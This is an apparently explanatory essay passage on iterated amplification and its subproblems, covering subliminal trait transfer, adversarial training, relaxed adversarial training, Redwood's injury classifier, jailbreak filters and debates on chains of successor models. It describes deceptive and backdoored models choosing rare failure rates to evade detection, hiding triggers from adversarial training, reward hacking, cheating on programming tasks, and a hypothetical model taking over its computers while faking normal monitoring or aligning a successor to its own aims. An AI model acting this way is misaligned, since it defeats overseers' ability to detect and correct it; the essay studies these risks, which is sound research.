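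The same mechanism could also help. If A[n] is corrigible, the student might acquire its corrigibility along with its answers, including parts of it that the training questions never tested. These studies show how preferences and malicious behaviour spread, but researchers would still have to test whether something as complicated as corrigibility does too.

Later work found that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to LoRA, a common way to reduce the computation needed for training. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to them. The adjustment's "rank" sets how complicated it can be. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal was. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves,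 it mentioned them in 20.8 per cent of answers at rank 8 and 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared.

The preference also depended on the model's standing instructions. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4 per cent to 19.9 per cent when the test instructions identified the model as ChatGPT rather than Qwen, and to 12.9 per cent with no instructions. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen", which appeared in the instructions during both training and testing. Switching off the adjustment at that word nearly removed the preference, and switching it on only there restored most of it. This agrees closely with Christiano's argument, since the unwanted trait relied on computation that had run on every training example.

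Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a way to detect the trait during training. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations in a particular direction. As the student learned from the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. The researchers could see this while the student was processing number sequences, before anyone asked it about animals. When they removed that direction from the teacher, almost none of the trait passed on.

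This is the clearest support for looking inside the model as it trains. But Blank and colleagues knew which direction to check because they had written the teacher's instruction. Developers looking for an unknown flaw would see activations shift in many directions and have to work out which mattered.

Their explanation also suggests that developers could distil each group into an unrelated model as a precaution. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, so a teacher's numbers carry little meaning for a student that began with other weights. The precaution might not be enough, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects, as an amplified group's questions would.

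These experiments cover one round of copying. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts them with research on model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on AI-generated data over many generations. Iterated amplification would involve both copying and many generations, since it would repeatedly copy a model's successors.

### Copies of well-behaved teachers

In each of these studies, the bad behaviour came from something researchers had done to the teacher, the examples or the scoring. The comparison models, trained without that interference, are closer to what Christiano had in mind, and they behaved well. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their tests, the models didn't become misaligned. GPT-4.1 models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, even with the cue that brought out such answers from the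 others. Students that learned number sequences from an ordinary teacher showed almost none of the shift that Blank and colleagues measured.

This is some evidence that distillation doesn't usually create harmful aims by itself when the teacher and the scoring are sound. But the comparison models learned narrow tasks in a single round, and the researchers tested them for misbehaviour they already knew how to provoke.

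Dubiński and colleagues also found that the source of the training examples matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the wrong answers acceptable. The instruction later triggered misaligned replies 21.6 per cent of the time when another model had written the answers, and 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar instructions triggered none. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. A model in Christiano's chain would learn mostly from answers that copies of its predecessor had helped to write, so it might get some of this benefit. But the group's answers are supposed to be better than its predecessor's, and the benefit shrinks as they differ more from what the model would have written.

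The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate a clean result can establish. The secure-code models answered about 5,600 ordinary questions in total. Even if none of the answers had been misaligned, that would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate on similar questions was below about one in 1,900. But Christiano wanted a model that would never fail malignly on any question.

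## Whether the remaining problems can be handed to mainstream machine learning

Rare failures also concern people outside alignment, since anyone who builds a speech recogniser or a driverless car wants it to behave acceptably on inputs unlike its training data. In his March 2016 post, Christiano described most of the missing parts of iterated amplification, apart from informed oversight, as "more-or-less traditional AI challenges". If he was right, the few people working on alignment could leave much of the remaining work to the far larger field of machine learning.

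He gave two reasons for this strategy in his 2017 overview. Alignment research was short of time and labour, not ideas, and funders could achieve a lot by supporting existing work that happened to be relevant. But he warned against assuming that a problem will get solved just because somebody is working on it. The strategy also left out amplification, since the only organisation he named as working on roughly that problem was Ought, a non-profit.

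### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, is the best-known attempt to restate worries about AI as ordinary research problems. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It argues that researchers can discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to imprecise speculation. It presents five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

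| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The objective leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | Asking people about every object takes too long |
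| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Learning by trial and error is itself dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | The training data didn't cover the new place |

Two of these are close to Christiano's subproblems. Distributional shift is part of what he called robustness, and scalable oversight loosely resembles informed oversight. Amodei and colleagues assume that the designer knows the right objective or can find out by asking a person, and that the only difficulty is that asking often is impractical. The owner of the phone can say whether it was rubbish, but in Christiano's plagiarism example, the overseer could study the essay indefinitely and still not know that the AI had copied it.

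The paper also shows that a precise measure can fail to capture the worry behind it. One way to limit side effects is to penalise a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future state. An agent that can only press or not press a single button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million houses. If somebody nearby writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment is as high as possible, even if its actions change nothing that matters. Amodei and colleagues pointed out both flaws and hoped that a variant of the measure would do better.

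### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano wanted a solution to be secure, competitive and scalable. He thought these goals should distinguish alignment research, and that the AI community rarely considered them explicitly.

Christiano thought alignment researchers should not judge a method the way people judge most software, by using it and finding that it usually works well enough, because such methods often fail once an adversary is involved. A secure method has to work even under the worst conditions, so researchers need arguments for it as well as tests. He hoped only that a system would never respond to a bad input by trying to hurt people, as long as people kept physical control of the hardware and the training process.

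Alignment methods need to be competitive because safety alone is easy to achieve, for example by building a spreadsheet instead of a powerful AI. Christiano gave two reasons for insisting that aligned systems be nearly as competitive as unaligned ones. First, when a safety method forbids a useful technique, researchers can easily see the disadvantage but not how large it will become, and they tend to guess optimistically. Second, rivals would have to agree to use a less competitive method, since a country that slowed its own AI industry would risk falling behind a less careful one.

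Scalability rules out methods that work only because today's systems are weak. For example, an agent with a slightly wrong reward function may behave well until it is clever enough to exploit the error. Christiano expected the scalability requirement to exclude any approach that relies on hand-written reward functions.

One commenter on the overview thought these demands were very hard to meet and might not be necessary. Researchers could spend years looking for a provably robust method without finding one or learning that it is impossible. Meanwhile, the systems people built might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Christiano wanted researchers to uncover a fundamental obstacle if the demands proved too strict, but the commenter doubted that thinking alone would do so.

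The same commenter also objected that they could not explain how solving every problem researchers were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust. If the objection is right, mainstream machine learning could solve all of those problems and still leave line 3 of the induction argument unproved.

### Searching for failures

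In adversarial training, developers alternate between searching for catastrophic inputs and training on them until the search finds no more. But a harder search might still find some. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 23 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

Now suppose developers stop after a year and release a million copies of the model, and each copy runs into new situations as fast as the adversary could produce them. In one year, the copies would reach the 43rd failure. Developers would have fixed 23 of these and never seen the other 20. The number of copies is invented, but Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the developers could not.

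The number of corrections people must make depends on how much a model learns from each one. If correcting one example also fixes a large family of similar failures, developers may need only a manageable number. If the model learns little beyond the example itself, people have to find and correct most failures one by one, and the work can grow exponentially.

### Proving that there is nothing to find

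Verification is an attempt to prove that no bad input exists, rather than search for one. Checking every input individually is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible 100-word messages. A useful proof therefore has to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once.

One way to get such a proof is to give the attacker more power than any real attacker has. Suppose a program adds x and 1 − x, where the attacker chooses x between 0 and 1, and a total above 3 counts as a catastrophe. A real attacker always gets a total of 1. An imaginary attacker who could choose the two numbers separately, each between 0 and 1, still couldn't get more than 2, which proves the program safe without testing any value of x. But if a total above 1.5 counted as a catastrophe, the imaginary attacker would succeed and the proof would fail, although the program would still be safe. Giving the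 attacker extra power makes proofs shorter, but it can cause false alarms like this one.

This works for adding numbers because "above 3" is exact. Christiano saw two obstacles to using verification on powerful AI. The first is that the models are very complicated, which he thought might be manageable if developers trained models to be easy to verify and checked only an easy property that the model satisfied with room to spare. The second looked to him, at first sight, more like a deal-breaker. A proof needs an exact specification of what the system must never do, and nobody can write one for "catastrophe".

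Christiano proposed using the overseer as the specification. The overseer is a person or group, so developers would first need a model of it, which seems only to move the problem to that model. Christiano thought this still helped, because the overseer's model would be used only for checking and could be very slow. Developers could thus turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. Amplification could supply the slow model, since anyone with a trusted model of H also has a trusted model of a group made up of H and copies of it. Developers would still need to establish the trusted model of H in some other way.

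Another option was to drop the written specification. Developers would take a checker that can recognise a catastrophe, extend it to judge the imaginary attacker's moves as well, and train an adversary against it. The result would be a statistical claim about the system, which is weaker than a traditional proof.

Christiano didn't consider any of these satisfactory alone. One commenter replied that most verification methods assume quick, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an amplified overseer takes a lot of resources. The commenter also expected a worst-case guarantee to need far more queries than training did, with the ratio growing as the environment became more complicated. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general. If almost any model would satisfy the safety property, and the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity to learn, verification might need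 few resources beyond those used for training. The disagreement depends on whether "never behaves catastrophically" is an easy property in this sense, and neither of them had evidence about it.

### Describing a failure without producing it

Some failures can't be reproduced in training because nobody can construct the input that triggers them. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Nobody has publicly found them. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the factors, which it could check with one multiplication. An adversary can't produce this signal during training without factoring the number, but somebody may well publish the factors one day, when the model is in use.

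His remedy was to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger, working at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, developed this idea in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he calls such a description a pseudo-input. The descriptions need some restriction, because otherwise the adversary could write "any input that makes the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass.

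Hubinger's solution was to weigh each description by how likely it is to come true. The penalty for a model is roughly

P(the description fits an input in real use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it does)

and the adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest. If the overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model will encounter the factors of RSA-2048, and a 90 per cent chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.18. Nobody has to factor anything.

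The overseer that estimates these probabilities is the amplified group, Amplify(H, A[n]). In *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, Rohin Shah says that an adversary has to be more capable than the model it trains, or it will miss some of the situations in which the model misbehaves. Amplification is one way to get such an adversary, so adversarial training and Christiano's scheme depend on each other.

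Hubinger later combined the two in his survey of 11 proposals. The new model is trained both to imitate the group and to lower the group's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. He thought developers would probably have to build such checks into training to stop deception from developing, because a model that was already deceptive could trick the tools used to inspect it.

The 2019 proposal names two problems that this leaves:

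- The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer acceptable when it consists partly of copies of the model it oversees. An older model that developers already trust could do the checking, and could look back through the training history for the point where bad behaviour began.
- The oversight problem is how even an acceptable overseer can judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can produce.

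Hubinger acknowledged that his version moved much of the difficulty from the adversary to the probability estimates. The overseer can only make good estimates if it can see inside the model. He concluded that transparency is the core problem, and that the hardest condition to meet is that a capable model must exist that can also show it is acceptable. Relaxed adversarial training therefore reduces one of mainstream machine learning's problems to one that Christiano had hoped it would help to solve.

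### How far ordinary testing can go

A simpler hope is that a model that behaves well throughout a long period of training will go on doing so. Hubinger worked out when this is justified. Suppose that training and real use are indistinguishable, that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and that the model gets through m steps of training without a failure. The chance of at least one failure in the next n steps is then

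n / (m + n + 1)

After a million test steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1 per cent in the next thousand steps, about 50 per cent in the next million, and about 99 per cent in the next 100 million. Testing therefore gives good assurance only if people use the model much less than they tested it, but people use commercial AI systems much more than they test them.

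The formula assumes failures are accidental, but a deceptive model could choose its failure rate. If a model can't tell training from real use and aims to misbehave at least once after release, its best strategy is to misbehave at random, very rarely. If people will use it 100 times as much as developers tested it, the best rate gives developers about a 4.5 per cent chance of catching it in training, and gives the model about a 94.5 per cent chance of getting through training uncaught and then misbehaving after release.

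### Redwood Research's attempt

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far adversarial training could reduce a failure that people could recognise. Daniel Ziegler, the study's first author, explained it in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Following Christiano, he divides alignment into finding a good training signal and using it to train a system that almost never makes a catastrophic mistake. Redwood worked only on the second part.

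Ziegler contrasted the project with academic research on robustness. Academic studies typically test whether a change too small to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Redwood wanted a system that never did one particular bad thing, whatever the input. It also wanted far more reliability than is typical in academic work, where accuracy under attack might be 50 per cent. Ziegler said academics dislike benchmarks on which systems already score nearly perfectly, because they leave little room to compare methods. Christiano's worst-case guarantee concerns that near-perfect range.

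The experiment used a language model that read three sentences of a fan fiction story and added a fourth. The "catastrophe" was a sentence in which somebody suffered a new injury. Redwood trained a separate classifier to reject such sentences and didn't retrain the language model, which generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

This arrangement makes mistakes more likely than they first appear. Suppose that 95 per cent of the possible continuations of a violent scene contain an injury, and that the classifier misses one injury in a thousand. It would reject about 19 sentences for each safe one it accepts, and each rejected sentence was another chance to miss an injury. The final sentence would contain an injury about 1.9 per cent of the time.

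People played the adversary, in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury and tried to get them past the classifier, with its score visible as they typed.
- GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, rewrote successful attacks in many different ways, and people checked which versions still contained an injury.
- Contractors edited violent passages using a tool that marked the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements for them.

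Fully automatic attacks were less useful because they can change the meaning of a passage, so a person still has to read the result and decide whether anyone in it gets hurt. If a program could decide that reliably, Redwood would have used it as the classifier.

Before adversarial training, filtering with the classifier already reduced the rate of injuries in ordinary stories from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent, close to the lowest rate Redwood could measure. Redwood could also set the classifier to be very cautious without making the stories noticeably worse. Adversarial training didn't measurably improve the failure rate on ordinary stories, and it only about doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

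In Christiano's example, removing the easiest remaining failure also doubles the time to the next one. Doubling that time is worthwhile in each of 30 rounds, but it is a tiny gain for a technique that was supposed to make failure practically impossible. The classifier became harder to beat with the methods it had trained against, but Ziegler, who called the results "a little bit disappointing", thought it had probably made little progress against some other methods.

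The disappointing result was partly due to the experiment's design. Redwood defined injury so broadly that many test cases were ambiguous. Ziegler wished they had defined the catastrophe narrowly and trained the classifier to avoid a wider range of cases, which would have left a margin of safety. The stories were also less varied than Redwood intended, because somebody had accidentally sorted them alphabetically before taking the first part, so a large share were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The result is weak evidence that adversarial training must fail, but stronger evidence that a careful team couldn't get a worst-case guarantee from it even when any reader could recognise the catastrophe.

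### Stronger filters and stronger attacks

Far more people have since begun working on a version of this problem, because companies have a commercial interest in stopping users from getting dangerous information out of language models. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the restrictions.

In January 2025, Anthropic reported on filters similar to Redwood's. It wrote rules describing forbidden content, had a language model produce many examples, and trained classifiers on them to check the user's messages and the model's replies. On 10,000 automatically generated attacks, the success rate fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The filters increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and raised the share of ordinary traffic that was blocked by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest the next month, four participants still got through all eight levels. This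 is a much better result than Redwood's, but the filters covered forbidden subjects that the company could describe in advance.

Other defences have done worse under determined attack. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded against most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although attacks had almost never succeeded in most of the original tests. The low failure rates in those tests had often reflected weak attacks, which is the risk Christiano had described when an adversary finds no failures.

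Larger models help somewhat. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* finds that defensive training takes relatively fewer resources as models grow, which is the trend Christiano wanted. But that work targets a fixed level of resistance to particular attacks, and *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that how much a larger model helps depends heavily on the attack.

Proposed alignment schemes may be especially vulnerable to adversarial attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that most of them use helper models to train or check a main model, and fail if the main model can exploit its helpers. Mainstream research has concentrated on human attackers, but here the attacker is the main model, which improves with every round.

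### What the handover left out

Adversarial training can even make this kind of failure harder to see. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. Adversarial training then taught some models to recognise the cue more accurately, so they behaved well on the adversary's imitations of it and badly on the real one. A developer who checked only whether the adversary still found failures would have thought the training had worked.

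The handover has therefore worked best where the two fields share a goal. Mainstream researchers have developed attacks that take fewer resources, filters that are harder to beat and better ways to measure what is lost by making a system safe. A team that built iterated amplification could use all of this. But the work mostly addresses failures that a person or a simple rule can recognise, assumes an attacker outside the system and reports success as a rate. Christiano needed a guarantee about failures that only an amplified overseer might recognise, in a model that might fail only on an input nobody can construct. That guarantee also depends on informed oversight, which he had set apart from the traditional challenges in 2016.

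Ziegler's suggestion for later work would narrow the gap. The catastrophes that alignment researchers fear require a model to carry out a specific, coherent series of actions, such as taking over the computers it runs on while making the monitoring look normal. A model is very unlikely to do this by accident, so developers could aim to rule out a small set of competent, deliberate actions, with a wide margin around it, and tolerate ordinary mistakes. This turns Christiano's distinction between malign and benign failures into a training target. The target is much less demanding than robustness to every error, but it is also further from what mainstream benchmarks measure.

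## Whether the subproblems can be solved without one another

Worst-case techniques need an overseer smarter than the AI in training. In iterated amplification, that overseer is a group of copies of an earlier AI. Developers can trust the copies only if they trained the earlier AI safely, which requires informed oversight and worst-case techniques. Described this way, each part of the scheme seems to require the others first.

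The table lists what developers need in the round that produces A[n+1].

| Task | What it requires | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging A[n+1]'s answers (informed oversight) | An aligned overseer smarter than A[n+1] | Amplify(H, A[n]) |
| Ruling out catastrophic behaviour (worst-case guarantee) | An overseer smart enough to recognise a catastrophe | Amplify(H, A[n]) |
| Training A[n+1] safely (distillation) | Informed oversight and a worst-case guarantee | The same round |
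| Building the group at an affordable cost (amplification) | Fast, aligned copies of A[n] | Distillation in the previous round |
| Combining the copies safely (amplification) | Rules for H to follow | No earlier round |

The dependence among these requirements is an ordinary induction. A[n+1] needs an overseer made of copies of A[n], which already exists, and A[n] needed one made of copies of A[n−1]. Developers would face a vicious circle if they had to meet all the requirements at once for the same AI, because a trustworthy AI would then need an overseer made of copies of itself.

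Programmers do something similar with compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a machine can run. They often write a language's compiler in the language itself and compile each new version with the previous one, though they have to write the first version another way.

The charge that the scheme presupposes an aligned superintelligence is logically wrong, because each round presupposes only an aligned AI slightly weaker than the one it produces. The charge can still be right in practice if nobody can make the first aligned AI, or if some step is too large.

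The induction also doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the design choices conflict. For example, how long each copy works affects every round, so it can't be settled in an earlier one.

### What no earlier round supplies

The rules for combining copies don't fit the chain, because H needs them from the start. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). H gives a planning question to several copies, each with different information, and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces an acceptable plan fastest. Armstrong expected that if H kept doing this, the models would be "extremely adept at manipulating H" within a few rounds. This could happen even if all the copies were aligned at the start,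 because the pressure comes from H stopping early.

Armstrong thought this case would be easy to patch, but he considered it disastrous to keep patching a method until nobody can find another flaw. He wanted a principled reason to think further flaws were very unlikely.

A round can also depend on rounds that haven't happened yet. A[n] learns from the questions in its own round but works as a helper in the next, where a stronger group asks different questions. One contributor to *Prize for probable problems* pointed out that developers can't train A[n] on those questions, because nobody knows what they will be. Christiano agreed that developers need a guarantee that covers questions they can't sample. He thought this looked hard, but significantly easier than the whole alignment problem.

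He hoped repeatedly dividing unfamiliar questions would turn them into familiar ones. He was also optimistic about training a model that never acts irreversibly on a wrong guess about what the user wants, but admitted this might be the "diciest part of the scheme".

### Solving one subproblem at a time

Yudkowsky and Langlois both argued that iterated amplification is redundant, because anyone who could solve its subproblems could build an aligned AI directly. One way to test this is to ask what researchers could build without amplification if they had solved a single subproblem.

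| What researchers can do | What they have without amplification |
|---|---|
| Judge any AI that is weaker than its overseer | Reliable oversight of AIs weaker than H |
| Guarantee that a model never does anything its overseer would recognise as catastrophic | A model that may still do harm too subtle for H to recognise |
| Copy any aligned system faithfully into a fast model | A fast copy of H, about as capable as H |
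| Make the first AI corrigible | A corrigible AI too weak to do much |

None of these gives developers an aligned AI more capable than people, but solving a more ambitious version of one subproblem would. If H alone could find out everything a much smarter AI knows, H could oversee that AI without a group. If developers could train H's corrigibility into a model far more capable than H, they wouldn't need the chain.

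That last case is Langlois's proposal to distill corrigibility directly from H. But copying a stronger teacher is a different task from training a student to surpass its teacher. The scheme needs only the first, and a proof about the first wouldn't cover the second. Langlois's argument, like Yudkowsky's, is therefore sound only for the ambitious versions.

Amplification is a special case because solving it alone would give researchers a capable aligned group, though the group might be hopelessly slow. The prize thread discusses what distillation adds, using searches through strings of bits. Suppose a group has to find a 30-bit string that passes some test. Trying every string takes about a billion attempts. But if an earlier round produced copies that find 20-bit strings almost at once, the group can fill in the first 10 bits in each of the 1,024 possible ways and have a copy search for the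 remaining 20.

One contributor objected that this depends on what the copies learned. They may be fast only because they know how valid strings usually begin. Once the group has chosen the beginning, that knowledge is useless and each copy again needs about a million attempts, so the group has saved nothing. Another contributor suggested also training the copies to estimate which beginnings are promising. This would speed up typical searches but not the worst ones, and the same contributor warned that copies that learn such shortcuts imperfectly might become less aligned.

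### What has to stay the same

An induction works only if each step preserves the property being carried forward. Armstrong doubted that alignment would be preserved this way, because most systems are aligned only within limits. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] does, and P[n] the courses of action open to it. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably keep A[n+1] aligned on T[n] using P[n]. But developers want A[n+1] to do more, so it has to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which he thought was much harder to ensure.

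Later in 2018, Christiano confirmed to Armstrong that he meant something stronger by "alignment". An aligned AI takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges more capable AIs in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge their own successors. Armstrong agreed that this property could pass down a chain, but expected one of four results:

- The property turns out not to survive the chain after all.
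- It survives, but only because it already contains everything the AI needs to know about human values, so the induction adds nothing.
- It survives, but is too narrow to make a powerful AI safe.
- It survives and makes the AI safe, but one or two rounds would have been enough.

He thought the last was the least likely. A commenter replied that the list seemed right for AIs that maximise some simple measure of value. An AI that knows it doesn't understand what people want, and asks them, could stay safe through many rounds before it understood human values. Christiano hopes corrigibility works like this.

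In a comment on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky doubted whether corrigibility has a simple core that developers can find by selecting ways of thinking that seem corrigible over short ranges of capability. A way of thinking might pass this test at every step and still change into something else over the whole chain.

### How small the steps have to be

Another prize entrant accepted almost all of Christiano's assumptions, including that security amplification, reliability amplification, informed oversight and the worst-case techniques would work, but still expected corrigibility to gradually be lost. Reliability amplification keeps each system close to its recent predecessors, but not to the original idea of corrigibility, so errors too small to notice could accumulate as in a random walk.

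How far such a walk goes depends on the errors. If each of 10,000 steps moves a system 0.01 units in a random direction, it typically ends up about 1 unit from where it started. If all the errors point the same way, perhaps because one kind of error is harder to see, it ends up 100 units away. But if each step also corrects 2 per cent of the existing deviation, random errors typically leave it only about 0.05 units away, however many steps there are. Christiano suspects that a somewhat corrigible AI will want to become more corrigible, which would provide this kind of correction.

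Developers could also make each step smaller, so that the overseer has a larger advantage, but they would then need more steps. Suppose the chain has to gain 100 points of ability. In each round, copying carries a fixed 0.1 per cent risk of losing alignment, and the gap between the AIs adds 0.02 per cent times the square of the points gained. With these invented figures, the risks are:

| Number of rounds | Points gained per round | Risk per round | Risk over the whole chain |
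|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 63% |

The risk is lowest, at about 9 per cent, with about 45 rounds. Smaller steps therefore help only while the gap is the main danger. The experiments on hidden traits suggest that copying can itself be unsafe, and if it is, taking more steps increases the risk.

### Where the chain starts

The induction also needs an aligned A[0]. In a 2017 online exchange, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people who dealt directly with an arbitrarily large AI they couldn't see inside would not survive. But he argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training changes a model gradually, so the AI in training is never far ahead of the smartest aligned AI that already exists. He wanted to maintain alignment as an invariant, a property that every step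 preserves, rather than "abruptly inject it into an extremely powerful system".

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that nobody is likely to get that far. On this view, even if A[0] is dim, the learning process that produces an aligned AI has to be so powerful that it could develop dangerous goals of its own. He also expected that a developer who skipped the chain would reach IQ 200 sooner.

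Christiano answered that A[0] would be a subhuman AI much like those of 2017, so anyone who thought the first step impossible should be willing to predict either that people couldn't align such systems or that the systems couldn't help with amplification. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky would choose the second prediction, on the grounds that neural networks would first need additions such as attention, memory and the ability to plan, and that these would make them dangerous. Christiano expected existing models to manage some amplification already, because he thought breaking a question into pieces was a fairly easy case.

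They disagree about whether the level of capability at which an AI becomes useful to the scheme (W) is lower than the level at which training one becomes dangerous (D). Christiano needs W to be far enough below D to leave room to build and check an aligned A[0]. On the view that Shlegeris attributed to Yudkowsky, W is at least as high as D.

In his February 2018 post on worst-case guarantees, Christiano suggested three ways to make A[0] more modest:

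- Developers could limit it to a small range of questions, for which a guarantee might be feasible. Armstrong's objection applies here, since an AI that is aligned on those questions may not be aligned on others.
- They could use a weaker model, which might be easier to verify but would also be less useful.
- They could leave people out and start from a small, explicit core of reasoning. This avoids learning from people, but somebody has to write the core, and nobody has.

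All three make D easier to avoid by lowering the capability of A[0], so they help only if amplification can start from very little.

### Chains of successors in 2025

The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), proposes a chain much like Christiano's. Developers first train agents they can trust on research tasks that would take a person 12 months. They then ask these agents to build a successor that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks, and so on. Ten doublings would extend the chain to tasks that would take a person about a thousand years.

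The reply suggests two ways for an agent to oversee a more capable one:

- Many 12-month agents could work together to score a single 24-month agent, which is amplification by another name.
- The overseers could hold back the answers, for example by collecting hard forecasting questions about events that have already happened. They could then grade an agent smarter than themselves, but only on questions with recorded answers.

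In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against using AI to solve alignment. They say an AI merely as capable as a person couldn't do it, and nobody could trust a smarter one before solving the problem. Soares had taken a similar position in late 2022. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a summary he helped revise, he thought there were deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research, including alignment research, would be dangerous. In the terms above, he puts W for alignment research above D.

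"If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine" disputes the need for genius, arguing that thousands of trustworthy AIs that can do year-long research tasks might be enough. It also argues that an AI trained to follow instructions on year-long tasks has no obvious reason to stop following instructions on similar ones. But it concedes that early agents might already be scheming against their developers.

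One critic in the discussion replied that this assumes the first step is solved, when Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. The critic warned developers against mistaking "systems that are not yet dangerous" for aligned ones. An AI may behave well only because it has had no opportunity to do otherwise, and the induction can't start from such a system.

The same critic doubted that solving alignment at one level of capability prepares an AI to solve it at the next. A fix that stops an overseer from inventing facts does little to help it solve the next problem, such as models that flatter their users. Similarly, in computer security, engineers patch old flaws while new features create more. If each level of capability brings its own kind of alignment problem, an overseer that solved the previous one has no special advantage with the next, even if the next AI is only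 slightly smarter.

Whether the next AI is only slightly smarter depends partly on the measure. In a separate 2025 discussion, an Anthropic researcher argued that capability was growing exponentially, so the gap between successive models was widening. Another participant replied that the gap looks constant on other scales. Suppose an AI completes tasks of a certain length half the time. If it could split a task twice as long into two halves, it would complete both 25 per cent of the time, while a successor with double the task length would complete the whole task 50 per cent of the time. On this measure, the gap between an overseer and its successor stays the same with each doubling. The Anthropic researcher answered that the relevant task is overseeing a smarter system, which may not split into halves.

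The researcher thought current models were quite well aligned and saw a reasonable chance that a chain would work, although Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review. The main worry was that a misaligned model could quietly align its successor with its own aims instead of its developers', and leave the successor to seize power. A chain might preserve misalignment as effectively as it preserves alignment.

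For a chain of successors to work, some AI therefore has to be both useful and already aligned, what it learns about overseeing one successor has to carry over to the next, and the losses have to stay small or correct themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares need only one of these conditions to fail, but their near-certainty requires a failure however developers build the chain. The strongest support for that near-certainty would be proof that no AI can help with alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to train. Evidence that current models sometimes cheat makes a safe start less likely, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

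## What happened to the unsolved subproblems after 2018

If dividing the alignment problem was progress, researchers should have solved some of the subproblems, shown that others are impossible, or stated them more precisely. Nobody has solved any of them to Christiano's standard. Researchers have tested amplification on harmless tasks and found a clear limit to it, and newer work takes up several of the other subproblems under new names.

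### Tests of dividing the work

The 2018 experiments on five toy problems came closest to running the whole scheme. Christiano and colleagues wanted to consult H as rarely as possible, so they trained a second model to predict how H would split a question and combine the replies. That model took H's place in the groups that produced the training data. The main model was always a little less accurate than the group it copied. The group was a little less accurate on questions one level harder, because answering one took several correct replies. Even so, the main model learned the tasks, using about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers.

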